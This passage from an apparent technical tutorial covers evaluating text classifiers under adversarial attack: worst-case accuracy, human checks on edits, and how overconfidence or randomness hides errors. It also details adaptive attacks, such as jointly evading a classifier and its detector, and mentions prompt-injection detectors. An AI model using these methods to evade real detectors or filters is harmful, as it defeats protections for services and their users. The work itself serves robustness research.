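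The planted versions should use every synonym that the threat model allows, including any missing from the attack's word list. Otherwise the test measures only how well the attack searches its own list, and a real attacker may have a better list.

### Combining results text by text

Two attacks often break different texts. Suppose a classifier gets ten texts right before any attack, and two attacks then run against it.

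| Attack | Texts broken | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% |
| Whichever works | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 30% |

Both the average of the two scores and the lower of the two are 60%, but an attacker who tries both attacks leaves only three texts correct. To calculate this, the researcher counts a text as correct only if it survives every attack:

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ 1[f(aⱼ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ],

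where aⱼ(xᵢ) is the version of text i that attack j returns. The same calculation applies to restarts, to the results of different beam widths, and to the unaltered text, which the attacker can always leave as it is.

Readers can't work out the combined accuracy from the separate scores. It would be 60% if A and B had broken the same four texts, and 20% if they had broken eight different ones. Papers that publish only one score per attack leave readers with a range at least this wide.

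Li and colleagues' benchmark has this problem. These are three of their results on AG News with BERT, as accuracy under attack in percent.

| Defence | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| Training on adversarial examples | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |

FreeLB++ had the best score under every attack on IMDB, but on AG News it was almost 8 points behind RanMASK under BERT-Attack. Its lead over the other two defences is about 13 points under TextFooler, but only 3 to 4 points if each defence is judged by the attack that lowers its accuracy most. Accuracy under that worst attack is still only an upper limit on combined accuracy, the share of texts that are classified correctly under every attack. TextFooler and BERT-Attack each broke enough of the texts FreeLB++ had classified correctly that together they could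 in principle have broken all of them. The per-text results would show how many they broke between them, without any new attacks.

### Limits on edits

Attacks need limits on what they may change, and these limits can bias the result in either direction. If they are too tight, the attack misses errors that a real attacker could cause. For example, a cap of 10% of words, rounded down, allows no changes in a nine-word sentence, so adversarial accuracy on such sentences equals clean accuracy under any word-replacing attack. If the limits are too loose, the attack can change the text's meaning, and the classifier may be right to change its answer.

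Li and colleagues wanted every attack in their benchmark to work under the same rules, and set four limits:

- The edited text must score at least 0.84 on a measure of sentence similarity, a value from earlier work.
- Each word has at most 50 possible substitutes. They tried increasing numbers with five attacks on BERT, and accuracy had almost stopped falling by 50.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in IMDB, which they chose in a similar way. This allows about 13 changes in an average news story and 20 in an average film review.
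- The number of queries is at most 50 times the number of words.

Raising the attack budget until accuracy levels off is a sensible way to keep the attacks strong without wasting queries. But the drop in accuracy only measures damage to the classifier, so people could still disagree that the edited texts keep their labels.

The query limit suits greedy attacks, which consider each word once. Li and colleagues also tried a genetic attack and PSO, but left them out because they were slow and did poorly within the limit. They argue that unlimited attacks would be unfair to defenders because almost no model stays accurate against very many queries. Limiting queries is a reasonable way to keep the comparison practical, but real attackers need not keep to the limit. The scores apply to attackers who search greedily and stop at the limit.

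Another approach is to report accuracy at several levels of editing, as Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) recommend in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. They made at least 100 altered versions of each text at each level. For some versions they followed fixed rules without consulting the classifier, and for others they focused on the words that most affected the classifier's confidence. Some of their results for a RoBERTa classifier are shown below, as accuracy in percent. "Average" is the average share of versions classified correctly, and "worst case" is the share of texts for which every version was classified correctly.

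| Level of editing | Unguided, average | Unguided, worst case | Guided, average | Guided, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 73.5 | 2.1 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 0.3 | 65.5 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 18.8 |

The average is useful for estimating the effect of accidental changes such as typing errors. An attacker who can try many versions needs only one that works, so security depends on the worst case.

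Guided edits did more damage on average, but unguided edits had a far lower worst case. One likely reason is that the guided versions of a text all change the same few important words, so 100 of them explore less than 100 unguided ones. A researcher who used only guided edits, assuming they were the stronger attack, would have reported 66.3% at the lowest level, where unguided edits reached 35.5%.

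Chen and colleagues also combine the levels into one score. Starting from the heaviest edits, they update

Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ,

where θₜ is the accuracy at the next lighter level. With β = 0.5, half the weight falls on the lightest edits, which are the most likely to keep a text's meaning. They recommend a smaller β for giving more weight to heavy edits, but in this formula a smaller β gives them less. The separate levels are more informative than the combined score in any case, since readers can decide for themselves which amount of editing is realistic.

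### Checking edited texts with people

Automatic limits let through many edits that people would reject. Chen and colleagues show BERT-Attack changing "I love the way" to "I hate the way" at the start of a positive review. They asked annotators to judge the output of three attacks, and found that only 25.5% of texts with substitutes suggested by a language model were valid, 20.0% of those with synonyms, and 31.5% of those with typing errors. Their standard is strict, because a text also counts as invalid if its meaning has changed but its label hasn't.

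In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested something more relevant to a classifier's score. They showed people short Yelp reviews, without the originals, and asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The table gives the answers for unaltered reviews and for 50 successful examples from each of three attacks at their strongest setting. TYC and HotFlip both use the classifier's gradients to choose replacement words.

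| Reviews | Same sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

People didn't always agree with the original label even on unaltered reviews, so those reviews are an essential baseline. Agreement was 17 points below that baseline for TextFooler's examples and 53 points below it for TYC's. At this setting, TYC's examples were close to useless as evidence of classifier errors, because people split almost evenly between the three options.

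Counting changed words doesn't show whether an edit preserves meaning, because replacing one adjective can reverse the opinion in a short review. HotFlip's examples scored 80 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the original texts, yet people called about four in five of them bad paraphrases.

Edits that change the correct label make classifiers look less robust than they are. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argue that the literature exaggerates the success of attacks on text. Human checks can roughly correct for this. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly, and an attack then changes its prediction on 70 of those 90, reducing accuracy to 20%. If people find that the correct label stayed the same in only 49 of the 70, only those 49 are real errors, and the estimated upper bound on accuracy under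 attack is 41%.

However, 41% is only an upper bound on accuracy under this attack. The attack stopped as soon as it flipped the label, so it might have found valid edits for some of the 21 texts whose edits were rejected if it had kept searching. The researcher can forbid the rejected edits and resume the search on those texts. If that would take too much computation, the researcher can report that accuracy under this attack is between 20% and 41%.

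The amount of checking depends on the kind of edit. Howe and colleagues inserted strings that cannot change the correct label in two of their tasks, and they checked a random sample by hand for the others. Attacks with hundreds of edits need much more care. In one of Tamber and colleagues' examples, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic and the passage is about trees. After 113 word swaps, the passage ranks first, but it now mentions rats craving coffee. It still doesn't answer the question, but it is no longer completely unrelated. For a prompt-injection detector, the equivalent check is whether the edited injection still works on the language model, because missing an injection that no longer works isn't dangerous.

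### Sampling error

Attacks are slow, so researchers often test on only a few hundred texts. If a classifier gets 50% of 200 texts right under attack, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 43% to 57%. With Li and colleagues' 1,000 texts, it extends about 3 points on either side. The 1.1-point difference between FreeLB++ and training on adversarial examples under BERT-Attack could therefore easily be due to chance.

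The interval estimates how the same attack, with the same budget, would do on other texts from the same source. It doesn't account for stronger attacks. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the top of the interval is the useful end. In this example, true robust accuracy is probably no higher than about 57%, but it could be as low as zero.

Human checks also have sampling error. With 50 examples per attack, the margin of error on TextFooler's 69% in Xu and colleagues' results could be as much as 13 points. The gap between that figure and the 86% for unaltered reviews is only slightly larger than chance would explain, while TYC's gap is far larger.

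The usual formula for the margin of error fails when an attack never succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true success rate is r, the chance of no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This is 5% when r is about 3%, so seeing no successes on 100 texts is still compatible with a success rate near 3%. For small rates, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success. Wilson intervals, which Howe and colleagues use for one of their tasks, also work when none or all of the attacks succeed. For no successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

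These calculations assume independent trials. A hundred attempts on each of ten texts produce 1,000 attempts, but the results depend on which ten texts the researcher picked. The effective sample size for the confidence interval is therefore closer to ten than to 1,000.

Two defences can be compared more precisely on the same texts than on separate samples, because only the texts on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 200 texts, 30 survive the attack only with defence A and 14 only with defence B. A leads by 16 texts, or 8 points, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 14 points. With two separate samples of 200 texts, and accuracy near 50% on each, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so an 8-point lead could be due to chance. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs.

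## Defences that hinder the attack's search without removing the errors

Many attacks choose each edit by checking how it changes the classifier's confidence. A defence can make these changes too small or too erratic to guide the attack. The attack then fails more often, although the classifier still mislabels as many of the texts that the attacker could have written as it did before.

### What happens when confidence stops changing

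TextFooler uses the classifier's confidence both to rank the words and to choose each substitute. A single swap rarely flips the label, so the attack has to build up many small drops in confidence. If confidence stays at exactly 1 whatever the attack tries, all the words tie and no substitute looks better than another. The attack can then succeed only if it tries a swap that flips the label on its own.

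A classifier can cause this simply through the way it turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. The usual method is softmax:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

Here l_c is the logit of label c, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. With two labels, the confidence depends only on the gap between their logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

Suppose an edit reduces the gap from 4 to 3.

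| Temperature | Confidence before the edit | Confidence after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.953 |
| 0.1 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

At temperature 1, the edit lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.029, a drop the attack can use. At temperature 0.1, single precision, a common number format for neural networks, rounds the confidence to exactly 1 both before and after the edit, so the edit appears to have no effect. This rounding happens whenever gap / T is above about 17.3. At temperature 0.1, that includes every text on which the original classifier was more than about 85% confident.

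Changing the temperature of a trained classifier divides all its logits by the same positive number. This doesn't change which logit is highest, so every text keeps the same label. True robust accuracy depends only on the labels, so changing the temperature can't improve it. If the accuracy measured under attack rises, the attack is finding fewer of the errors that are still there.

### Obfuscated gradients in image classifiers

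Researchers first studied this problem closely in image classifiers. Attacks on images usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker. They describe three causes:

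- a step in the defence has no gradient or gives a wrong one;
- the defence is random, so one measurement of the gradient is unreliable;
- the computation is so deep that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a machine learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Using attacks designed to get around this, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while keeping to the threat model in each original paper. The attacks reduced the accuracy of four of the seven to 0%. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

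Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence may be obstructing the attack:

- an attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access;
- random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate;
- the attack still fails on some inputs when it may change them without limit.

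Most of these checks also work for text. For example, if an attack is allowed to replace every word with any other word and still can't change the label, its search must be failing. But a defence can obstruct an attack and still pass all of these checks.

Temperature had already caused a false result with images. Defensive distillation trains a network at a high temperature on another network's predicted probabilities. The temperature goes back to 1 when the network is in use, to make its predictions more confident (*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, 2016). In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner tested this on handwritten digits with a training temperature of 100. The network had learned to compensate for the division by 100 by making its logits much larger, and their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482.

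An existing attack succeeded on only 0.45% of images against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner raised its success rate to 96.4% by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient and making two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had given no protection.

### The same effect in text classifiers

Raina and colleagues showed in 2024 that extreme confidence in a classifier also hinders attacks on text. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, tweets labelled by emotion, and news stories from AG News. They then attacked the classifiers with BAE, TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, using TextAttack's default settings. In one experiment they only lowered a trained classifier's temperature, and in others they changed the training.

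The table gives DeBERTa's percentage accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes. "Recalibrated" means the attack searched against a copy of the classifier whose confidence had been brought back to a normal range.

| Classifier | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82 | 17.80 | 20.11 | 20.05 |
| Same classifier, lower temperature | 54.35 | 17.82 | 65.60 | 21.64 |
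| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 47.22 | 18.79 | 59.10 | 21.11 |
| DDi-AT | 56.54 | 18.36 | 66.73 | 22.89 |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.02 | 17.73 | 67.02 | 25.74 |

Lowering the classifier's temperature tripled its accuracy under TextFooler without changing any predicted labels, but recalibration removed the whole gain. Under BAE, the same change raised accuracy only from 31.39% to 37.71%, so a test with BAE alone would have shown a much smaller false gain. On AG News, lowering the temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%.

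DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training from image research that combines the training signals from several altered versions of each example. Raina and colleagues traced its overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same size. Updates normally shrink as a model fits its training data. Keeping them the same size probably keeps pushing the logits apart after the model already classifies the examples correctly. DDi-AT's average confidence on benign reviews was 99.97% with normalisation and 96.98% without it.

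Gradient normalisation raised an ordinary classifier's score under TextFooler from 17.82% to 47.22%, although it is not a defence. Someone who added it to a new defence but not to the baseline could easily attribute the 29-point difference to the defence.

Uncorrected scores can also lead a grid search to the wrong settings. Raina and colleagues tried five versions of DDi-AT, with different numbers of altered examples and search steps. Under PWWS, a search on uncorrected scores would have picked the version with the highest score before recalibration (61.07%), which had the lowest score after it (23.08%). The version with the lowest score before recalibration (31.68%) scored 29.92% afterwards, so DDi-AT may help somewhat with the right settings.

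Raina and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing how each attack ranked a review's words for the ordinary classifier and for the lower-temperature copy. The rank correlation averaged only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. The two classifiers always agree on the label, so the temperature change alone made the attacks start with different words.

### Two ways to recalibrate

The simpler correction fits a temperature on benign data. The evaluator needs the classifier's logits for a set of labelled validation texts, and finds

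T* = the T that minimises Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; T),

where yᵢ is the correct label of text xᵢ. This loss heavily penalises a classifier for being almost certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a two-label classifier has a logit gap of 40 on every text but is right on only 90% of them. The best fit brings its confidence down to 90%, which requires 40 / T = ln 9, so T is about 18.2. An edit that reduces the gap from 40 to 30 now lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.84, and the attack can see it.

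The evaluator divides the classifier's logits by T*, runs the attack on this rescaled copy, and then gives the altered texts to the original. Every text that fools the copy also fools the original, because the two always give the same label.

The second correction searches for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage:

T* = the T that minimises adversarial accuracy on the validation texts.

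Raina and colleagues found that adversarial accuracy is high at both extremes of temperature and low in between, so a standard search method can find the minimum. They searched using DeepWordBug, then tested the chosen temperature with all four attacks. The search is much slower than fitting the temperature to benign data, because every temperature it tries requires another run of the attack.

The direct search was needed for a classifier whose high temperature reduced its average confidence to 50.00007%, only about a dozen single-precision steps above one half. Under DeepWordBug, this classifier scored 32.18%, compared with 20.11% at its normal temperature. Fitting a temperature to benign data lowered the score only to 31.52%, while the direct search lowered it to 21.98%.

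The fit had failed, since the average confidence afterwards was still 50.00004%. An evaluator can catch this by checking that the average confidence after fitting is close to the classifier's accuracy.

Other calibration methods can make the problem worse. Raina and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits more than one number to the logits. On the classifier with a lowered temperature, accuracy under TextFooler was 34.55% (±17.90 points) with Platt scaling and 17.82% with temperature fitting. A paper that reports recalibrated scores should therefore name the calibration method. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical study, recommends more broadly that researchers report failed attacks together with the search procedure and not as evidence of robustness.

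### Attackers who see only labels or rounded scores

Both corrections require the logits. Researchers testing their own classifier have them, so they can always recalibrate. Whether an outside attacker can do the same depends on what the classifier returns.

An attacker who gets unrounded probabilities for every label can often work out what they need. With two labels,

gap / T = ln(probability of the predicted label / probability of the other label).

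In the example at temperature 0.1, the predicted label's probability rounds to 1 both before and after the edit. But the other label's probability rises from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, and single precision can store both numbers because it is far finer near 0 than near 1. The attacker can use this rise to see that the edit helped, until gap / T reaches about 87. There, single precision begins to lose accuracy and soon rounds the smaller probability to 0.

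If the service rounds to two decimal places, the attacker sees 1.00 and 0.00 both times and can't recover the gap. An unmodified TextFooler would then have very little to guide its search. Raina and colleagues did not test recalibration without logits, so their results don't show how well such an attacker could do.

The attacker could also prepare texts against an ordinary classifier and send those to the defended one. This worked poorly against DDi-AT, which still scored 52.47% on TextFooler examples made against the undefended DeBERTa, far above the 18.36% it scored after recalibration. Adversarial examples usually lose much of their effect on a new model, yet for three of the four attacks, the transferred examples did more damage than attacking DDi-AT directly. This resembles one of the warning signs from image research, where an attack with less access to the classifier does better than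 one with more.

A better option is an attack that needs only the predicted label. Lowering the temperature does not change the labels, so the attack proceeds exactly as before. Extreme confidence can therefore protect a classifier no better than hiding its scores would.

Attackers often have to work without confidence scores because most real-world services do not provide them, according to Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *LBA*. Their attack replaces random words with synonyms until the label flips, then restores some of the original words. It keeps trying other synonyms in the changed positions and counts how often each position is involved when the label flips. It uses these counts in place of the confidence scores that TextFooler relies on. Guo and colleagues report that it did better than earlier label-only attacks on six language models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

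*TextHacker* (2022) compares a label-only attack with two attacks, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation (PSO), that also use confidence scores. With 2,000 queries per text, the label-only attack beat both on most of the text classification datasets and models. With 500 queries, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it beat the genetic algorithm but not PSO.

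Hiding the scores seems to hinder an attacker who can make only a few queries, but it doesn't stop one who can make more. The comparison is incomplete because the two score-based attacks search with a population of candidates, and a greedy attack such as TextFooler might make better use of a small number of queries. Label-only attacks also start with many altered words and then reduce the number, so strict limits on editing may stop more of them.

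A company may reasonably round or hide scores to make attacks harder. It should describe this as a limit on what attackers can see, and report the classifier's robustness separately, because the protection would be lost if the model leaked or the service changed.

### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also propose a defence that divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, during training, then sets the temperature back to 1 when the classifier is in use. The model has to learn larger gaps between its logits to reach the same probabilities, and the researchers suggest that an attacker then needs a larger change to flip the label.

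Training at a high temperature resembles defensive distillation without the second network, and it has the same side effect. A DeBERTa classifier trained at a temperature of 200 scored 56.62% under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes before recalibration and 26.83% after it. The comparable classifier trained at temperature 1, also with gradient normalisation, scored 18.79% after recalibration.

The gain that remained after recalibration is therefore about 8 points. Comparing the uncorrected 56.62% with the corrected baseline would have given a gain of 38 points, almost four fifths of which came from hindering the attack. The defence lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point. After recalibration, it also gained 3.4 points under BAE, 10.1 under PWWS and 14.1 under DeepWordBug, which makes it a useful defence on this dataset.

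The 26.83% has a spread of ±4.57 points between training runs, so the exact gain under TextFooler is uncertain. Raina and colleagues also used the simpler correction here, fitting one temperature to all the benign texts. Some texts may have much larger logit gaps than others, so their confidence could stay close to 1 after the correction. Searching for the most damaging temperature would test the remaining gain more strictly.

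They claim that a developer can choose the training temperature using one attack and expect it to suit others. Their detailed results support this for the four attacks they tried. On Rotten Tomatoes and the tweets, the best temperature was 200 for every attack. On two other datasets, CoLA and QNLI, the best temperature differed between attacks, but tuning on any one of them would have lost less than 2 points under any other. But all four attacks search greedily and change words or characters, so the claim may not hold for attacks that insert strings or search differently.

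The best temperature differed between datasets. On MRPC, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 38.83% to 43.92%, while 50 lowered it to 31.88%. On AG News, accuracy fell from 29.46% at temperature 1 to 23.50% at temperature 20, and raising the temperature did not help under any of the attacks. But when Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of the news stories, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy from 32.33% to 38.33%. They don't know why the full dataset behaves differently.

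The choice also has to account for clean accuracy. On the tweets, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.53% to 11.82% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.72% to 85.67%.

### Wang and Lin's ranking without recalibration

A classifier trained at a high temperature and used at temperature 1 tends to be more overconfident than an ordinary one. Wang and Lin, who call high-temperature training TTSO, nevertheless say that TTSO and TTSO++ score highly in their benchmark because both methods correct overconfidence and so counteract the illusion of robustness.

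Wang and Lin do not describe any recalibration for the defences, and they ran both attacks with TextAttack's default settings. Their scores may therefore include the kind of false gain that Raina and colleagues warned about in the paper that introduced the method.

Both papers tested DeBERTa on the same film reviews, so their results can be roughly compared. Wang and Lin report that training with a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.94% to 47.84%, a gain of 38 points. Raina and colleagues used the same training temperature but then recalibrated the model, and they report a rise from 18.79% to 23.23%, or 4 points. The two teams may have used different versions of DeBERTa and different training procedures, but the ninefold difference is hard to explain unless much of the larger gain was false.

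The number of queries is weaker evidence of a problem with the search. On these reviews, TextBugger used an average of 53 queries against DeBERTa trained with adversarial label smoothing, which kept 46.53% accuracy, and 118 against TTSO, which kept 56.75%. An attack would try more edits if it had lost its guidance, but also if the classifier were truly harder to fool.

Recalibration would probably change the other defences' scores less. When Raina and colleagues trained with PGD and FreeLB without gradient normalisation, recalibration changed accuracy under TextFooler by less than 0.1 points. TTSO's lead over these methods could therefore shrink a lot. If its gain on the film reviews were only 4 points, it would score about 14%, behind the two forms of label smoothing at 17.45% and 17.92%. Label smoothing also changes a classifier's confidence, so those two scores also need checking.

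TTSO may still be the best defence in the benchmark, but the published scores don't establish this. They also don't establish that TTSO++, which has a small lead over TTSO, is more robust, because a different training temperature may affect the attack's search as well as the classifier's errors. Settling both questions would require recalibrating every classifier, including the undefended ones, and running the attacks again.

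### Randomised outputs

Randomness can hide the effect of an edit even when confidence is in a normal range. Suppose a classifier adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its confidence, and an edit lowers the true confidence by 0.03. If the attack queries the original and edited texts once each, the measured confidence will rise instead of fall about 42% of the time. A greedy search that makes hundreds of such comparisons will often choose the wrong word or substitute.

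The attacker can average over repeated queries:

average confidence in x = (1/k) Σᵢ F(x; rᵢ),

where F(x; rᵢ) is the confidence in the correct label on the i-th run, with random choices rᵢ. The standard deviation of the average is 0.1 / √k. With 100 queries for each version, the chance of misjudging the edit falls from 42% to under 2%.

Athalye and colleagues use the same idea against image classifiers that transform their input at random. At each step, their attack averages the gradient over several random transformations to find an image that fools the classifier under most of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a huge number of possible random choices need not make an attack much harder, because an input that fools the classifier under a moderate number of them will often fool it under others too.

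Averaging over 100 runs takes 100 times as many queries. Random outputs, like rounded scores, can therefore be a real obstacle for an attacker who pays for each query, but they are a much smaller obstacle for one who has a copy of the model.

SHIELD's partly random weights may have hindered the greedy attacks that Le and colleagues ran against it. Rerunning those attacks with scores averaged over repeated queries would show how much of its gain in robustness remains.

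For a defence that makes random choices, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends first holding those choices fixed, so that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, and attacking that version. If the attack still fails, it probably isn't working properly, and its failure against the full defence is little evidence of robustness. Once it succeeds, the researcher can gradually bring the randomness back and check that the success rate begins to fall.

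A randomised classifier also makes it harder to say what counts as a successful attack. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may have stopped because of an unlucky draw. If each of 300 harmless edits has an independent 1% chance of getting a wrong label, the attack will "succeed" on 95% of texts, but almost all of those texts will get the right label if they are classified again. The score therefore understates the classifier's robustness against an attacker who has only one attempt.

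Randomness that hinders the attack's search also helps an attacker who can keep trying. If a randomised spam filter lets a message through 5% of the time, sending it 50 times gives a 92% chance that at least one copy gets through. A filter without randomness that blocks the message once will block it every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attempts and is often unnecessary for its robustness. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible, both in use and in evaluation.

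When a defence needs randomness, researchers should run the classifier many times on each text the attack produces, with new random choices each time. The average share of wrong labels is the success rate for an attacker with one attempt. For an attacker with 50 attempts, researchers should report the share of texts that the classifier mislabels at least once in 50 runs.

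## Attacks designed against a particular defence

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence, by someone who knows how it works, after its developers have fixed every detail. Rerunning TextFooler on a defended classifier isn't an adaptive attack, because TextFooler searches the same way as it would without the defence. An adaptive attacker can change any part of the search.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains why a defence should be tested with attacks designed against it. Researchers developed the existing attacks and chose their default settings by trying them on earlier defences, so an attack may fail against a new defence only because nobody has adjusted it. A test with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is a bare minimum, because it can show that the defence is useless but not that it works.

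### Thirteen defences that failed

Developers tested almost none of their new image defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had made the results reliable. They attacked 13 defences from three leading machine learning conferences and reduced accuracy well below the published figure for every one, although almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate under attack than an undefended baseline.

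The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Some developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, but had not adapted the attack to their own defence. No single attack strategy would have worked against all 13 defences.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of how often adaptive evaluations go wrong. But they reported on every defence they picked, not only the ones they broke. They also contacted the developers of all 13 defences, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

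### How to run an adaptive evaluation

The evaluator first needs a complete description of the defence, including the code, the weights, any thresholds and the threat model. The attack has to stay within that threat model. If the threat model limits the attacker to changing 10% of the words, an attack that changes 30% may reveal a practical weakness, but it doesn't refute the claim that the defence withstands 10%.

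The defence may keep some information secret, as long as its owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't work it out from queries. Random numbers newly drawn for each text meet both conditions. A fixed list of numbers added to the classifier's outputs fails the second, because an attacker who knows what the outputs should be can find the list by subtraction.

The next step is to run existing attacks and find out why they fail. The defence might correct the edits, flag the edited texts, or obscure the effect of each edit on the confidence scores, as an overconfident classifier does. Each explanation suggests a different change to the attack. Tramèr and colleagues wrote down possible weaknesses after reading each defence's paper, then looked for more in the source code.

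The evaluator then needs an objective, which is the number that the attack maximises. It should cover every component of the defence, and a higher value should always mean that the attack is closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective consistent. If the objective is inconsistent, even a perfect search can return texts that don't fool the system. An inconsistent objective was one of the problems in 5 of the 13 cases. In 7 of the 13, it was important to attack the whole defence, including any processing of the input before classification.

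Sometimes one or two components provide most of the protection in a complicated defence, and an attack aimed only at those is easier to build and debug. The evaluator still has to measure the attack's success against the complete system.

Before drawing conclusions from a failed attack, the evaluator should check that the search works, for example by planting errors for it to find. Trying more than one search method also helps, since the choice of method or its settings mattered in 5 of the 13 cases.

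After any change to the defence, the evaluation has to start again with new attacks, because the attack that prompted the change is no longer a fair test.

### A classifier with a detector

Suppose a sentiment classifier has a detector in front of it that blocks suspicious texts. A standard attack, which queries only the classifier, fools it on 80 of 100 texts. The detector blocks 72 of those 80, so the attack gets past the complete system on 8.

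The 8% is a correct result for an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but it doesn't measure how well a search that takes both scores into account would do. For each of the 72 flagged texts, the attack returned the first version that flipped the label. Other versions may flip it without triggering the detector, but the attack didn't search for them. The true success rate of the best attack could be anywhere from 8% to 100%.

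To attack both components, the evaluator can define two margins for an edited text x′:

- m(x′) = the highest confidence in any wrong label − the confidence in the correct label;
- d(x′) = t − s(x′), where s is the detector's score and t is the threshold at which it flags a text.

The attack succeeds only if both margins are positive. Their sum is not a consistent objective, as these invented figures show.

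| Edited text | m | d | Sum | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The sum is higher for A, which the detector blocks. The smaller of the two margins is positive only when the attack succeeds, so it correctly ranks B above A.

This second objective can be harder to search with, because an edit that improves only the larger margin doesn't change it. An evaluator could therefore run two searches, one guided by the sum and one by the smaller margin, and count a text as broken if either finds a version with both margins positive. If the detector's scores are nearly all 0 or 1, they may need recalibrating before they can guide a search.

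The evaluator has to use the threshold that the developers intend to use in practice, and report its false positive rate.

### Defences that process the text first

An evaluator can test a rewriting defence in two ways. One is to attack the classifier alone, pass the resulting texts through the rewriter and count how many the classifier then gets right. The other is to send every query in the attack through the rewriter and then the classifier, so that the attack searches for edits that still cause errors after rewriting.

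Attacking the classifier alone can make a rewriter look much better than it is. Gupta and colleagues trained their rewriter to repair TextFooler's output, which is the kind of text such an attack produces. An attack that searches through both the rewriter and the classifier may find texts unlike any in the rewriter's training data. If a paper reports only that the defence restored the correct label on attacked texts, the result applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the rewriter.

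*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* tests Sample Shielding, which classifies random portions of a text and takes a vote, against unaware and aware attackers. Both develop the attack on a private copy of the classifier and submit only the finished text to the real system. The unaware attacker's copy has no defence, while the aware attacker's copy includes Sample Shielding. The tests covered three classifiers, three datasets and four attacks. These are the results for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, with random words as the portions.

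| | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples per text | 100 | 30 |
| Test texts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Clean accuracy with the defence | 86.8% | 85% |
| Accuracy under attack | 74.4% | 80% |
| Published attack success rate | 19% | 6% |
| Success rate relative to the defended clean accuracy | 14% | 6% |

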